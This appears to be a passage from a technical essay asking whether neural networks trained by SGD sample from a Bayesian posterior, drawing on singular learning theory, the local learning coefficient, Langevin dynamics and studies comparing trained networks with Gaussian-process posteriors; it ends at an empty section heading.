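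A toy experiment by Gan and Isola shows how the neighbourhood of a network's pretrained weights reflects the pretraining data. They trained a small network to continue curves, added noise to its weights 1,000 times, and gave each noisy version the beginning of a straight line. After pretraining on waves, lines, steps and other shapes, the noisy versions continued the line in many different ways, which resembled those shapes. After pretraining on straight lines alone, nearly all of them continued it straight. Without pretraining, noise of the same size barely changed the network's function.

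The language-model results are harder to interpret as measurements of a prior. Some of the improvements came from better-formatted answers, not better reasoning. The models used to measure the effect of size had also gone through instruction tuning after pretraining, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the results. And the experimenters chose the size of the noise themselves, but a prior for predicting real fine-tuning would need a width that matches how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

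## When does the ideal posterior prefer a simpler but less accurate network?

In the mouse example, policy B could be more probable than the more accurate policy C because its prior probability was nine times as large, and this ratio stayed fixed as data accumulated. When weights vary continuously, a simpler solution's advantage grows with the amount of data, but more slowly than the penalty for its errors. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, describes both rates and gives an approximate number of examples at which a simple, less accurate network stops being more probable. Its basic case is log loss at β = 1, which is ordinary Bayesian inference.

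### Why a bell curve does not fit

For many statistical models, the posterior becomes a bell curve once there is enough data. When a coin's bias is estimated from many tosses, for example, the posterior is a bell curve centred on the observed share of heads, with a width proportional to 1/√n after n tosses. This holds for regular models, in which different weights always give different predictions and every small change in the weights changes the predictions to first order.

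Neural networks meet neither condition. For example, take a network with two weights that outputs w₁·w₂·x. If the right output is always zero, the network is perfect whenever either weight is zero. These perfect settings form a cross, and no bell curve has that shape. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls such models singular and notes that almost all models with hidden layers or hidden variables are singular.

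The Laplace approximation, a common way to estimate posterior probabilities, fits a bell curve at the posterior's peak and divides by a measure of the curvature there. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) warns against using it for neural networks. In the two-weight example, the loss is flat in at least one direction at every perfect setting, so the method divides by zero.

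### Measuring the room around a solution

The theory replaces the bell curve with V(ε), the volume of weights near a solution w* whose expected loss on new data exceeds that of w* by at most ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a measure of a trained network's complexity. A lower λ means that more of this volume remains when ε is small.

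Simple losses show how this works. Each has its minimum at zero, and the weights range from −1 to 1:

| Loss | Volume within ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 |
| w₁² · w₂² | 4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 |

The first row follows because w² is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The last row shows the loss of the two-weight network, up to a constant factor. At ε = 0.0001, the nearly perfect settings fill 5.6 per cent of the square for w₁² · w₂², but only 0.008 per cent for w₁² + w₂². The extra logarithm in the last row also adds volume. The multiplicity, a whole number m, records such logarithms and is 2 in the last row and 1 in the others.

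In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2. Each weight that affects the loss quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, and a weight with no effect adds nothing, so 2λ works as a count of effective parameters. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the approximate number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved.

λ does not measure how sharply the loss curves. The losses w² and 100w² both have a λ of 1/2, although the second is much steeper. λ therefore differs from the flatness that helped Dziugaite and Roy's bound, where the width of a minimum mattered directly. It also depends on the data distribution as well as the network.

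### Watanabe's free energy formula

The posterior probability of a region U of weights is proportional to the integral of φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) over that region. Minus the logarithm of this integral is the region's free energy, F(U), so a region with lower free energy is more probable. For a region whose best weights are w*, Watanabe's formula is

F(U) ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

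The first term is the total training loss of the best weights over all n examples. It grows in proportion to n, so with enough examples even a small disadvantage in average loss determines which network the posterior prefers.

The second term arises because the weights must be specified more precisely as the data accumulate. The exponential gives little probability to weights whose total loss is much more than 1 above the minimum, which means an average loss more than about 1/n above it. The remaining volume is about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. For a single weight with loss w², the integral of exp(−nw²) is √(π/n), so the free energy contains exactly ½ log n.

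The multiplicity term changes very slowly as n grows. The constant term depends on the prior density near w* and the curvature of the loss. If one solution has a thousandth of another's prior density, its free energy is higher by log 1,000, or 6.9, however large n is. At other temperatures, nβ replaces n in the terms that grow with n, so cooling the posterior has much the same effect as adding data. Elliott and colleagues have extended the formula from loss to regret.

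### The critical sample size

Suppose region A contains a simple solution and region B a more accurate but more complex one. Keeping only the two largest terms, the difference in free energy is

F(A) − F(B) = n(L_A − L_B) − (λ_B − λ_A) log n

A is more probable while this difference is negative. Setting it to zero gives the critical sample size n*:

n*/log n* = (λ_B − λ_A)/(L_A − L_B)

With a gap of 10 in λ and 0.01 in loss, the right-hand side is 1,000, and n* is about 9,100. The change is abrupt:

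| n | Cost of A's extra loss | Cost of B's extra complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 69.1 | over 10^25 to 1 for A |
| 8,700 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 41 to 1 for A |
| 9,500 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 30 to 1 for B |
| 20,000 | 200.0 | 99.0 | over 10^43 to 1 for B |

Physicists would call this a phase transition, like the freezing of water. The rule has the same form as the one for the mouse's policies, but with n^10 in place of a fixed ratio of priors. Shrinking the gap in loss to 0.001 raises n* to about 117,000.

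If B has both a lower loss and a lower λ, B is more probable at every n where these two terms dominate. If the losses are equal, the region with the lower λ becomes increasingly probable as n grows.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Checking the formula requires a network small enough to sample its posterior. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses one that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. Its task is to compress six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two numbers and then reconstruct the inputs. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane and adds an adjustable constant, called a bias, to each output, for a total of 18 parameters.

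Chen and colleagues proved that the slope of the loss is zero when the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. They calculated λ exactly for three arrangements:

| Arrangement | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth input ignored | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, constant guess for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so 17 of the 18 directions matter for the hexagon, and λ is 17/2. For the plain pentagon, small changes to the ignored input's arrow and bias also have no effect. This gives it three more free directions and lowers its λ by 3/2, to 7.

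The two-term formula gives an n* of about 445 for the transition from the plain pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues also included a constant term for the prior, which is a standard normal distribution. Because the hexagon has longer arrows, its prior density is only about a sixteenth of the pentagon's, which raises the prediction to 601. When they sampled the posterior for ten data sets at each size, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

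This is good evidence that the theory describes a real posterior, but it also illustrates the main objection to using the formula. Watanabe derived it for n tending to infinity, and a constant that becomes negligible in that limit changed the prediction by about a third. Constants could matter far more in large networks. Suppose two solutions each have a million weights, with average squared values of 1.00 and 1.01. Under a standard normal prior, their free energies differ by 5,000 from this alone, while a gap of 10 in λ contributes only 138 at a million examples. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) makes the same general point that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. Nobody can sample the full posterior of such a network to check whether the approximation holds.

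### Does SGD make the same jumps?

Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started 30 runs near four-cornered arrangements in one experiment, and 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100 in another. The loss often stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. Nearly every plateau matched one of the arrangements they had already classified, and the estimated λ rose at each drop in loss. Fewer than a third of the 30 runs in the first experiment made any jump.

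Chen and colleagues recorded eight kinds of jump. Six were between four-cornered arrangements with different biases, one was from four corners to the plain pentagon, and one was from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess. None ended at the hexagon, even though their formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the plain pentagon at n = 1,000. If SGD had been drawing from the posterior, most runs would have ended at the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the plain pentagon and the hexagon may be too far apart, or the loss barrier between them too high, for SGD to cross in a reasonable time.

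They therefore propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever SGD jumps from one arrangement to another, the posterior's preference changes in the same direction at some sample size n. Their calculations support this for six of the eight jumps. For the other two, the predicted change comes at such a small n that the prediction depends on poorly known constants.

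The hypothesis allows the posterior's preference to change at any sample size, including one different from that of the actual training set. According to the published figures, the pentagon with a constant guess overtakes the plain pentagon at about 1,600 examples, but SGD made that move with 1,000. The hypothesis also allows a third arrangement to be more probable than both, as the hexagon is here. If we ignore constants, any jump that lowers the loss and raises λ has a critical sample size, because the equation for n* then has a solution. The hypothesis therefore mainly predicts that λ rises when SGD jumps. This prediction could have failed, but it held in this toy model.

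The match between plateaus also does not show that SGD behaves like a sampler, since the same loss landscape can shape both processes. Gradient descent slows down wherever the slope is close to zero, so it would linger near these polygons even if posterior probabilities had no effect on its path. In deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units, theorists have derived a similar progression from simple to complex solutions from gradient descent alone.

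The theory describes how the posterior changes as the sample size n grows, whereas training time is the number of steps SGD takes on a fixed set of examples. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two when studying grokking, the delayed switch from memorising to generalising. They use λ to rank the solutions and treat the timing of the switch as a matter of optimisation.

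### Estimating λ in larger networks

Exact values of λ exist for very few networks, so most experiments rely on an estimator from Lau and colleagues:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of sampled nearby weights − loss at w*)

The samples come from a Gibbs posterior with β = 1/log n and an extra penalty for moving away from w*. For a single weight with loss w², the sampled weights have variance 1/(2nβ), so their average loss is also 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2, the correct value. In a large network, Langevin dynamics produces the samples by adding random noise to the steps of gradient descent.

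Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which exact values are available. They could not calibrate it for ResNet18, an image classifier, and recommend comparing values between similar networks instead of trusting the absolute numbers.

The sampling also lacks a theoretical guarantee. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show that existing convergence proofs assume limits on how fast the slope can grow, and that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate these limits. They still recovered useful local information with several samplers, which current theory does not explain. In practice, the estimate can diverge if the steps are too large, fail to settle if they are too small, or be wrong if the sampler escapes to a better solution nearby. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at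 some points, although λ is always positive, but the estimates still ranked the arrangements correctly.

### Tests in transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked λ while training a language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever their estimate of λ levelled off, and only then looked for changes in what the model did. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which word fragments tend to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences. Over the next 10,500 steps it formed an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predicts whatever followed it then. They found no notable change in the fifth and last stage.

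These matches suggest that λ tracks real changes in a network's development. However, λ fell during the first part of the circuit's formation. In a second transformer, which Hoogland and colleagues trained on regression problems, it fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000 while performance on typical inputs kept improving. According to the two-term formula, a solution with lower loss and lower λ is more probable at every sample size, so a posterior would not concentrate on the earlier solution first. The discrepancy might come from terms the formula omits, or from the estimator, since the theory defines λ only at local minima and these networks were still in training. Hoogland and colleagues say that the falling stages still lack a full theoretical explanation, and that a causal link between λ and development has yet to be established.

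*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off between loss and complexity more directly. Each training sequence contained 16 numerical examples of a hidden linear rule, and the transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. The rules came from a fixed set of M. A transformer could learn ridge regression, which also works for new rules, or memorise the M rules and predict slightly better on the training distribution.

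With few rules, memorising should have both a lower loss and a lower λ, so training should go straight to memorising. As the number of rules, M, increases, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks. Training should then approach the general method, ridge regression, first and either abandon it later or still be using it when the run ends. The experiments followed this pattern. For M between 16 and 128, the transformers approached ridge regression and then moved on to memorising. At 362 rules and above, they stayed with ridge regression.

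Other researchers had already reported the temporary approach to ridge regression, so the newer evidence is the measurements of λ. The estimate for memorising networks rose with M and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the value of M where this approach first appeared. The estimate for memorising networks unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 rules. None of the transformers memorised the rules when there were 362 or more, so there was no memorising network to measure.

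The transformers' failure to memorise at large M also conflicts with the theory. Memorising has the lower loss for any finite M, so a posterior must eventually favour it. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether their transformers lacked the capacity to memorise so many rules, needed more training, had lost the ability to change, or were following a non-Bayesian principle.

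## Does noisy gradient descent sample from the posterior?

A training process can sample from the Gibbs posterior using only the local slope of the loss, as long as it adds random noise of the right size at every step. This method, called Langevin dynamics, is a standard way to sample from distributions too complicated to calculate directly. SGD also moves downhill with noise, because it estimates the slope from a small batch of data at each step. Near a single minimum, the two methods can behave alike. But in neural networks, SGD's noise varies with direction and with the current weights, so its long-run distribution is not, in general, a Gibbs posterior of the training loss.

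### Why Langevin dynamics settles into the Gibbs posterior

Apart from the constant Z, the Gibbs posterior is exp(−U(w)), where

U(w) = nβL(w) − log φ(w)

For a single weight, Langevin dynamics repeats the step

new w = w − η·U′(w) + √(2η)·ξ

Here U′ is the slope of U, the learning rate η sets the step size, and ξ is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution at each step.

Imagine a huge number of copies of the network taking these steps independently, and let p(w) be the density of copies at w. If the steps are small, two flows pass each point. The slope carries copies downhill, which gives a flow of −U′(w)·p(w). The noise moves copies in both directions equally, but more of them start on the crowded side, so there is a net flow of −p′(w) towards the emptier side. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel:

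U′(w)·p(w) + p′(w) = 0

Dividing by p(w) shows that the slope of log p(w) is −U′(w), so log p(w) equals −U(w) plus a constant, and p(w) is the Gibbs posterior. The same argument works with many weights, where each weight has its own slope and its own noise. Halving the noise variance would give a distribution proportional to exp(−2U) instead.

This stationary distribution does not depend on where the copies started. The prior enters only through the slope of −log φ(w). For a Gaussian prior, this slope pulls the weights towards zero, which is known as weight decay. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) write out this case in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*. With decay rate γ and noise strength T, the process samples from a Gibbs posterior with nβ = 1/T and a prior of variance T/γ. Doubling the noise therefore halves nβ and doubles the prior's variance. The experiments on simplicity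 bias took the distribution of starting weights as the prior, but Langevin dynamics reproduces that prior only if the weight decay matches it.

### Langevin dynamics with small batches

Calculating the exact slope of U requires all n training examples at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, estimate the slope from a small batch and still add the Langevin noise. In each step of this method, called SGLD, the Langevin noise has variance 2η and the error in the slope adds η²V, where V is the variance of the slope estimate. The ratio of the second to the first is ηV/2, so cutting the learning rate η a hundredfold makes the variance from the slope error a hundred times smaller relative to that of the Langevin noise.

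Welling and Teh shrink the learning rate towards zero, but slowly enough that the parameters can still move any distance. They tested this on a model with two parameters and 100 data points, using one example per batch and 10,000 passes through the data. The samples closely matched the true posterior, including its two peaks.

But smaller steps explore more slowly. In practice, people often keep the learning rate constant, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows that the samples are then too spread out. For a quadratic U and small steps, the variance is too large by a factor of 1 + ηV/2.

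A fixed step size can also make the process diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that this happens when the slope grows faster than linearly with distance. With U = w⁴ and η = 0.01, for example, a step from w = 8 lands near −12.5 and the next lands near 65. But a sampler that starts near zero would practically never reach 8, where the density is proportional to exp(−4,096). This may help explain why local sampling often works even where no theorem guarantees it.

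### SGD in a simple valley

Plain SGD has no deliberate noise, only the error from its batches. Take one weight with loss L = aw²/2, where a is the curvature, and suppose that the slope from a batch of B examples is aw plus random noise of variance s/B. One step of SGD multiplies w by (1 − ηa) and subtracts η times the noise. If the variance of w is v before the step, it is (1 − ηa)²v + η²s/B afterwards. In the stationary distribution the two are equal, which gives

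v = ηs/[aB(2 − ηa)] ≈ ηs/(2aB)

The approximation holds when ηa is much smaller than 1.

A Gibbs posterior for the same loss with a flat prior has variance 1/(nβa). The two variances match if

nβ = 2B/(ηs)

So the temperature of SGD is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect on the spread as halving the batch size, and lowering the learning rate during training resembles cooling. SGD imitates ordinary Bayesian inference (β = 1) when the learning rate is 2B/(ns), which is about 0.005 for 50,000 examples, batches of 128 and s = 1.

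Mandt and colleagues derived the general version for many weights. They include the prior in the loss and make four assumptions:

- The batch noise is Gaussian.
- Its variance stays the same throughout the region that SGD visits.
- The steps are small enough to treat SGD as a continuous process.
- SGD stays near one minimum, where the loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction.

In a linear regression that predicts wine quality, Mandt and colleagues measured a spread close to the one they calculated. This is a favourable case, because the loss in linear regression has a single valley with a simple shape. They say that the assumptions often fail early in training. Neural networks also break the fourth assumption at the end of training, because their perfect solutions form connected sets along which the loss is flat.

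### When the noise follows the curvature

With more than one weight, the match requires noise of equal strength in every direction. Suppose the loss has curvature 10 in a steep direction and 1 in a flat one, with η = 0.01 and B = 10. The table compares noise with s = 1 in both directions to noise whose variance s equals the curvature in each direction.

| Noise | Direction | Variance of the weight | Matching nβ |
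|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Steep | 0.00005 | 2,000 |
| Equal | Flat | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| Follows curvature | Steep | 0.0005 | 200 |
| Follows curvature | Flat | 0.0005 | 2,000 |

In the second case the weights have the same variance in both directions, whereas under a Gibbs posterior with a flat prior their variance would be ten times smaller along the steep direction, so no single temperature can match the variance in both. A specially shaped prior could correct the mismatch, but choosing it would require knowing the curvature of the loss, and therefore the data.

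Theory gives a reason to expect noise of this kind. With log loss, if the network's probabilities match the true ones, the variance of the slopes from individual examples equals the curvature. Real networks satisfy this condition only roughly, so the equality is approximate. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) use this approximation in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* but call it "somewhat crude". *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) adds that nobody knows when it is valid, and cites earlier arguments that it can be very inaccurate.

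The evidence that the noise is uneven is stronger. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the noise in three small image classifiers and found almost all of it in just 0.3 to 2 per cent of the possible directions. A recent review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), also describes the noise as extremely uneven and often heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a Gaussian (bell curve). *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) disputes the heavy tails, arguing that the noise has finite variance and approaches a Gaussian. But it also concludes that SGD departs from the Gibbs distribution, and that near an optimum the weights behave as if the loss curved equally in all directions, as in the second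 case above.

Mandt and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, SGD samples from the exact posterior if the learning rate in each direction is inversely proportional to the noise in that direction. In the example, this means taking steps ten times smaller in the steep direction. Setting these rates for a general network requires a matrix with as many rows and columns as there are weights, which is impractical for large models.

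The noise can also change as the loss falls. If a network with squared-error loss fits every example perfectly, every example's slope is zero, and so is the noise. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes earlier derivations in which the noise depends only on the current loss L. The stationary density is then proportional to L^(−c) for some constant c, so each halving of the loss multiplies the density by the same factor. In a Gibbs posterior, each further halving multiplies the density by a smaller factor, because the absolute change in the loss keeps shrinking. The general formula for SGD's stationary distribution was unknown when the paper appeared.

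### A different landscape, and movement that never stops

We can write any stationary distribution in Gibbs form if we are free to choose the energy. Chaudhari and Soatto do this for SGD by setting the temperature to η/(2B) and defining a potential Φ so that the density is proportional to exp(−2BΦ/η). They prove, for a continuous-time version of SGD, that Φ equals the training loss only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point. When the noise follows the curvature, as in the table, Φ curves equally in every direction, although the loss is steep in one direction and flat in the other.

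Their formula for SGD's stationary distribution contains no prior, or equivalently a uniform one. Once SGD reaches that distribution, its behaviour no longer depends on its starting weights. The stationary distribution therefore can't explain why short training runs might agree with a posterior whose prior is the distribution of starting weights.

Uneven noise can also keep the weights circulating. In the derivation for Langevin dynamics, the two flows cancelled at every point, but for a density to stay constant, only as many copies need to enter each region as leave it. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that uneven noise gives SGD a circulating component, assuming that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the circulating part of the motion neither gathers nor disperses the copies. In an artificial two-dimensional example with strong circulation, the weights loop around the saddle point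 between two minima instead of settling in either.

One experiment tested for loops in a real network by training a small one on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data, far more than most developers use. The changes in the weights from one pass to the next contained slow, repeating components, and the weights themselves stayed correlated over long periods. Rapid random jitter around a minimum would produce neither effect, but a slow drift along a nearly flat valley could produce both. The experiment is therefore better evidence that SGD had not settled into simple random jitter than that it was moving in closed loops.

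### Choosing between valleys

In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) study which minima SGD favours when the loss has many. This cannot be determined from the spread around one minimum. They find that, in the long run, the share of time SGD spends near each set of minima follows a Gibbs-like law with the learning rate as the temperature. The energy in that law depends on the noise as well as the loss, so the most visited minimum may not be the one with the lowest loss.

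In a one-weight example with invented numbers, a ridge in the loss separates two valleys. The deep valley lies 0.3 below the ridge and the shallow one 0.2 below it. The noise variance s is 3 in the deep valley and 1 in the shallow one. With small steps, SGD's preference depends on each valley's depth divided by its noise variance, which is 0.1 for the deep valley and 0.2 for the shallow one. If the batch size divided by the learning rate, B/η, is 100, multiplying the difference by 2B/η gives 20. SGD then favours the shallow valley by a factor of about e^20, or nearly 500 million, if we ignore the widths of the valleys. With s = 1 in both, it would favour the deep valley by the same factor.

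These are long-run shares, and in this example escaping from the shallow valley would take on the order of e^40 steps, or more than 10^17. Such long timescales also make it less reliable to analyse SGD as a continuous process, which is a common shortcut. Azizian and colleagues explain that this approximation becomes accurate over any fixed period as the learning rate shrinks, but the time needed to reach the stationary distribution grows exponentially, so errors can build up before the process gets there. They avoid the problem by analysing the separate steps directly.

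Their theorems require some noise in every direction at every point. A network that can fit all its training examples perfectly may break this condition, and Chaudhari and Soatto's measurements suggest that most directions have almost no noise anyway.

### Large steps, momentum and Adam

The exact variance for the one-weight valley is the small-step approximation multiplied by 2/(2 − ηa). This factor is about 1.05 at ηa = 0.1, 2 at ηa = 1 and 20 at ηa = 1.9. At ηa = 2, each gradient step moves the weight to the same distance on the other side of the minimum, and the variance becomes infinite.

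Liu and colleagues derive the same correction for many weights and show that it changes both the shape and the size of the distribution. If the covariance of the noise is proportional to the curvature, small steps spread the weights equally in all directions, while large steps spread them furthest along the steepest directions. With curvatures of 10 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.19, the variance in the steep direction is about 18 times that in the flat one. A Gibbs posterior would have less variance in the steep direction than in the flat one.

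Many developers use momentum, which adds a fraction μ of the previous step to the current one. Mandt and colleagues show that, for small steps, this multiplies the variance in every direction by 1/(1 − μ). At the common setting μ = 0.9, momentum therefore raises the temperature tenfold without changing the shape of the distribution. For large steps, momentum changes the shape too, according to Liu and colleagues' exact formula.

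Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, gives each weight its own step size, which it reduces for weights whose recent slopes have been large. The simple formula for temperature doesn't apply to Adam because the weights don't share one step size. Liu and colleagues found that, approximately, the variance of the weights under Adam is equal in all directions and proportional to the square of the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate would quadruple the variance, whereas for SGD with small steps it only doubles it.

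### Diffusion along flat sets of minima

Most of these calculations assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction around a minimum. When the minima form connected sets, singular learning theory predicts that the posterior concentrates where the local learning coefficient λ is lowest. Two recent papers examine whether noisy training also concentrates there.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) begin with how far the weights move during training. In ordinary diffusion, distance grows with the square root of time, or t^0.5. In three small language models that had already finished training, they found that distance grew more slowly during further training, with exponents between 0.32 and 0.49. They compare this to water seeping through soil, where dead ends and narrow channels slow it down. In their model, the exponent depends on λ and the spectral dimension, which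 measures how quickly the process reaches new regions.

Where λ is roughly constant, they derive a stationary density proportional to exp(−L/D), up to a scaling of the loss. D is an effective noise level that depends on λ and the spectral dimension. This is a Gibbs distribution whose temperature varies by region, so SGD would sample from a version of the posterior adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region.

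The derivation's weak point is that it replaces the uneven noise with noise of equal strength in all directions, the condition under which the Gibbs form was already known to hold. Hennick and De Baerdemacker justify this by proving that lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch can make the difference between the two arbitrarily small. But the difference shrinks only because all the noise shrinks. The ratio between the noise in steep and flat directions stays the same, and this ratio ruled out a Gibbs posterior in the two-weight example.

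The experimental support is also limited. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 small networks to separate two crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with the share of SGLD samples. After the adjustment, the shares were almost identical, with a KL divergence of 0.009. However, they chose the formula's length scale by checking which values fitted the SGD results, and they started SGLD from the best solutions SGD had found. The diffusion model also fitted two larger image classifiers almost perfectly, but with an exponent of 0.004, so distance grew by only about 3 per cent over 2,000 steps. They propose a link between the slowing of the diffusion and the rate at which λ changes only as a hypothesis, and they say that the theory is incomplete for Adam.

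*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies the simpler case of Langevin dynamics, whose noise is equal in all directions. In the earlier two-weight network with loss w₁²w₂², the perfect settings form a cross. The loss is flat along the arm where w₂ = 0, but noise keeps pushing w₂ slightly away from zero. The loss is then positive and falls as w₁ moves towards zero, the centre of the cross. The closer the network is to the centre, the further w₂ can stray. The noise therefore produces an average pull of strength 1/|w₁| towards the centre, which does not weaken as the temperature falls. In the low-temperature limit, the network should reach the centre and stay there.

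This agrees with Watanabe's formula. Every point on the cross has λ = 1/2, but the centre has multiplicity 2 and so has a larger volume of low-loss weights around it. If the loss is w₁⁴w₂² instead, the line w₂ = 0 has λ = 1/2 and the line w₁ = 0 has λ = 1/4. A network that starts on the line w₂ = 0 should move to the line w₁ = 0 and then wander along it indefinitely.

For a general loss, Larsson groups the minima by λ and multiplicity. A random process of this kind has a Dirichlet form, which determines how it moves. Larsson proves that, within each group, the rescaled form converges as the temperature falls to zero, and that the limit describes a well-defined random motion. He does not prove that the paths of the original process converge to this motion, or that the motions in different groups join into a single process. It is therefore still a conjecture that a network moves through groups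 with lower and lower λ, and even the argument for the cross is heuristic.

If the conjecture is right, noisy training could find solutions with low λ without crossing loss barriers. It would reach only those connected to its starting point by a path of perfect fits, whereas the full posterior gives weight to all solutions. It would also move slowly. If the noise in each slope is of size one, drifting a distance of one along the minima takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or a million at a learning rate η of 0.001.

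Larsson's method does not cover noise that follows the curvature, or networks with ReLU units, whose loss is not smooth enough. SGD with squared-error loss faces a more basic obstacle, because the batch noise disappears when the network fits the data perfectly, and the weights stop moving. Label-noise SGD is an exception. It randomly alters the labels at each step, so the noise persists even after the network has fitted the original data.

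## Do trained networks compute the functions that the posterior predicts?

SGD usually stops long before it could reach its stationary distribution, so that distribution is a poor guide to the networks developers get. A more direct test, which ignores the training dynamics, is to train many networks, record the function each one computes, and compare how often each function appears with its posterior probability. The frequencies and probabilities agree closely on some small image tasks. But with only a few dozen training images, the networks SGD finds are much better than those drawn at random from the posterior. Nobody can yet run this test on a large language model.

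### Sampling without noise

Gradient descent can sample from a posterior without any added noise, because its starting weights are random. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof of this for linear regression. Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁ + w₂ for its only training example, and the right answer is 2. The slope of the squared error is the same for both weights, so gradient descent moves them by equal amounts and never changes their difference. A run that starts at (1.5, −0.5) ends at (2, 0).

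Conditioning on the data has the same effect. If each weight has a standard normal prior, the sum and the difference of the weights are independent, so conditioning on a sum of 2 does not change the distribution of the difference. The endpoints of many runs therefore follow the posterior exactly.

In a neural network, the slopes change direction as the weights move, so this proof does not carry over. Mingard and colleagues offer a looser argument. Some functions occupy a volume of weights many orders of magnitude larger than others. Training probably also reaches the functions with vastly larger volumes from more starting points, and a tenfold preference by the optimiser would hardly matter against such differences. They compare training to evolution, which tends to produce the RNA shapes that random genetic sequences fold into most often, although evolution does not draw sequences at random.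 The argument concerns which function a search reaches first, so it does not require a stationary distribution.

### A million networks trained on digits

To test the idea, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times from different starting weights and stopped each run after the first pass with no training errors. They recorded each network's labels for the same 100 test images and counted two networks as computing the same function if all 100 labels agreed. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible labellings.

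Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and similar images tend to have similar outputs. Conditioning this distribution on the training labels takes only matrix algebra. They drew a million sets of outputs for the test images from the conditioned distribution and labelled each image by the sign of its output.

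The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 99.96 per cent of the draws from the Gaussian process and 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs. A few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of both samples. The two estimates of a function's probability usually agreed to within a factor of ten, which is a small difference given that an average labelling has a probability of about 10^−30. The average test error was 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process and 1.88 per cent for SGD.

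Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, with training sets of 301 to 45,000 examples. The correlation also held for several variants of SGD, for convolutional networks and for a network designed for text. When they added max-pooling, a common feature of image networks, the most probable function with a single test error became more probable under both the posterior and the optimiser. On the digits, the match became closer as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

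Training settings still affected test error. With log loss and the Adam optimiser, the average test error was 1.13 per cent for batches of 32 images, 2.20 per cent for batches of 128 and 2.67 per cent for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512, which gave the same ratio of learning rate to batch size as for batches of 128, reduced the error to 2.14 per cent. With squared-error loss, larger batches gave better predictions instead. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. That is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but a developer would care about a change that more than doubles the number of mistakes.

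### How much does the match prove?

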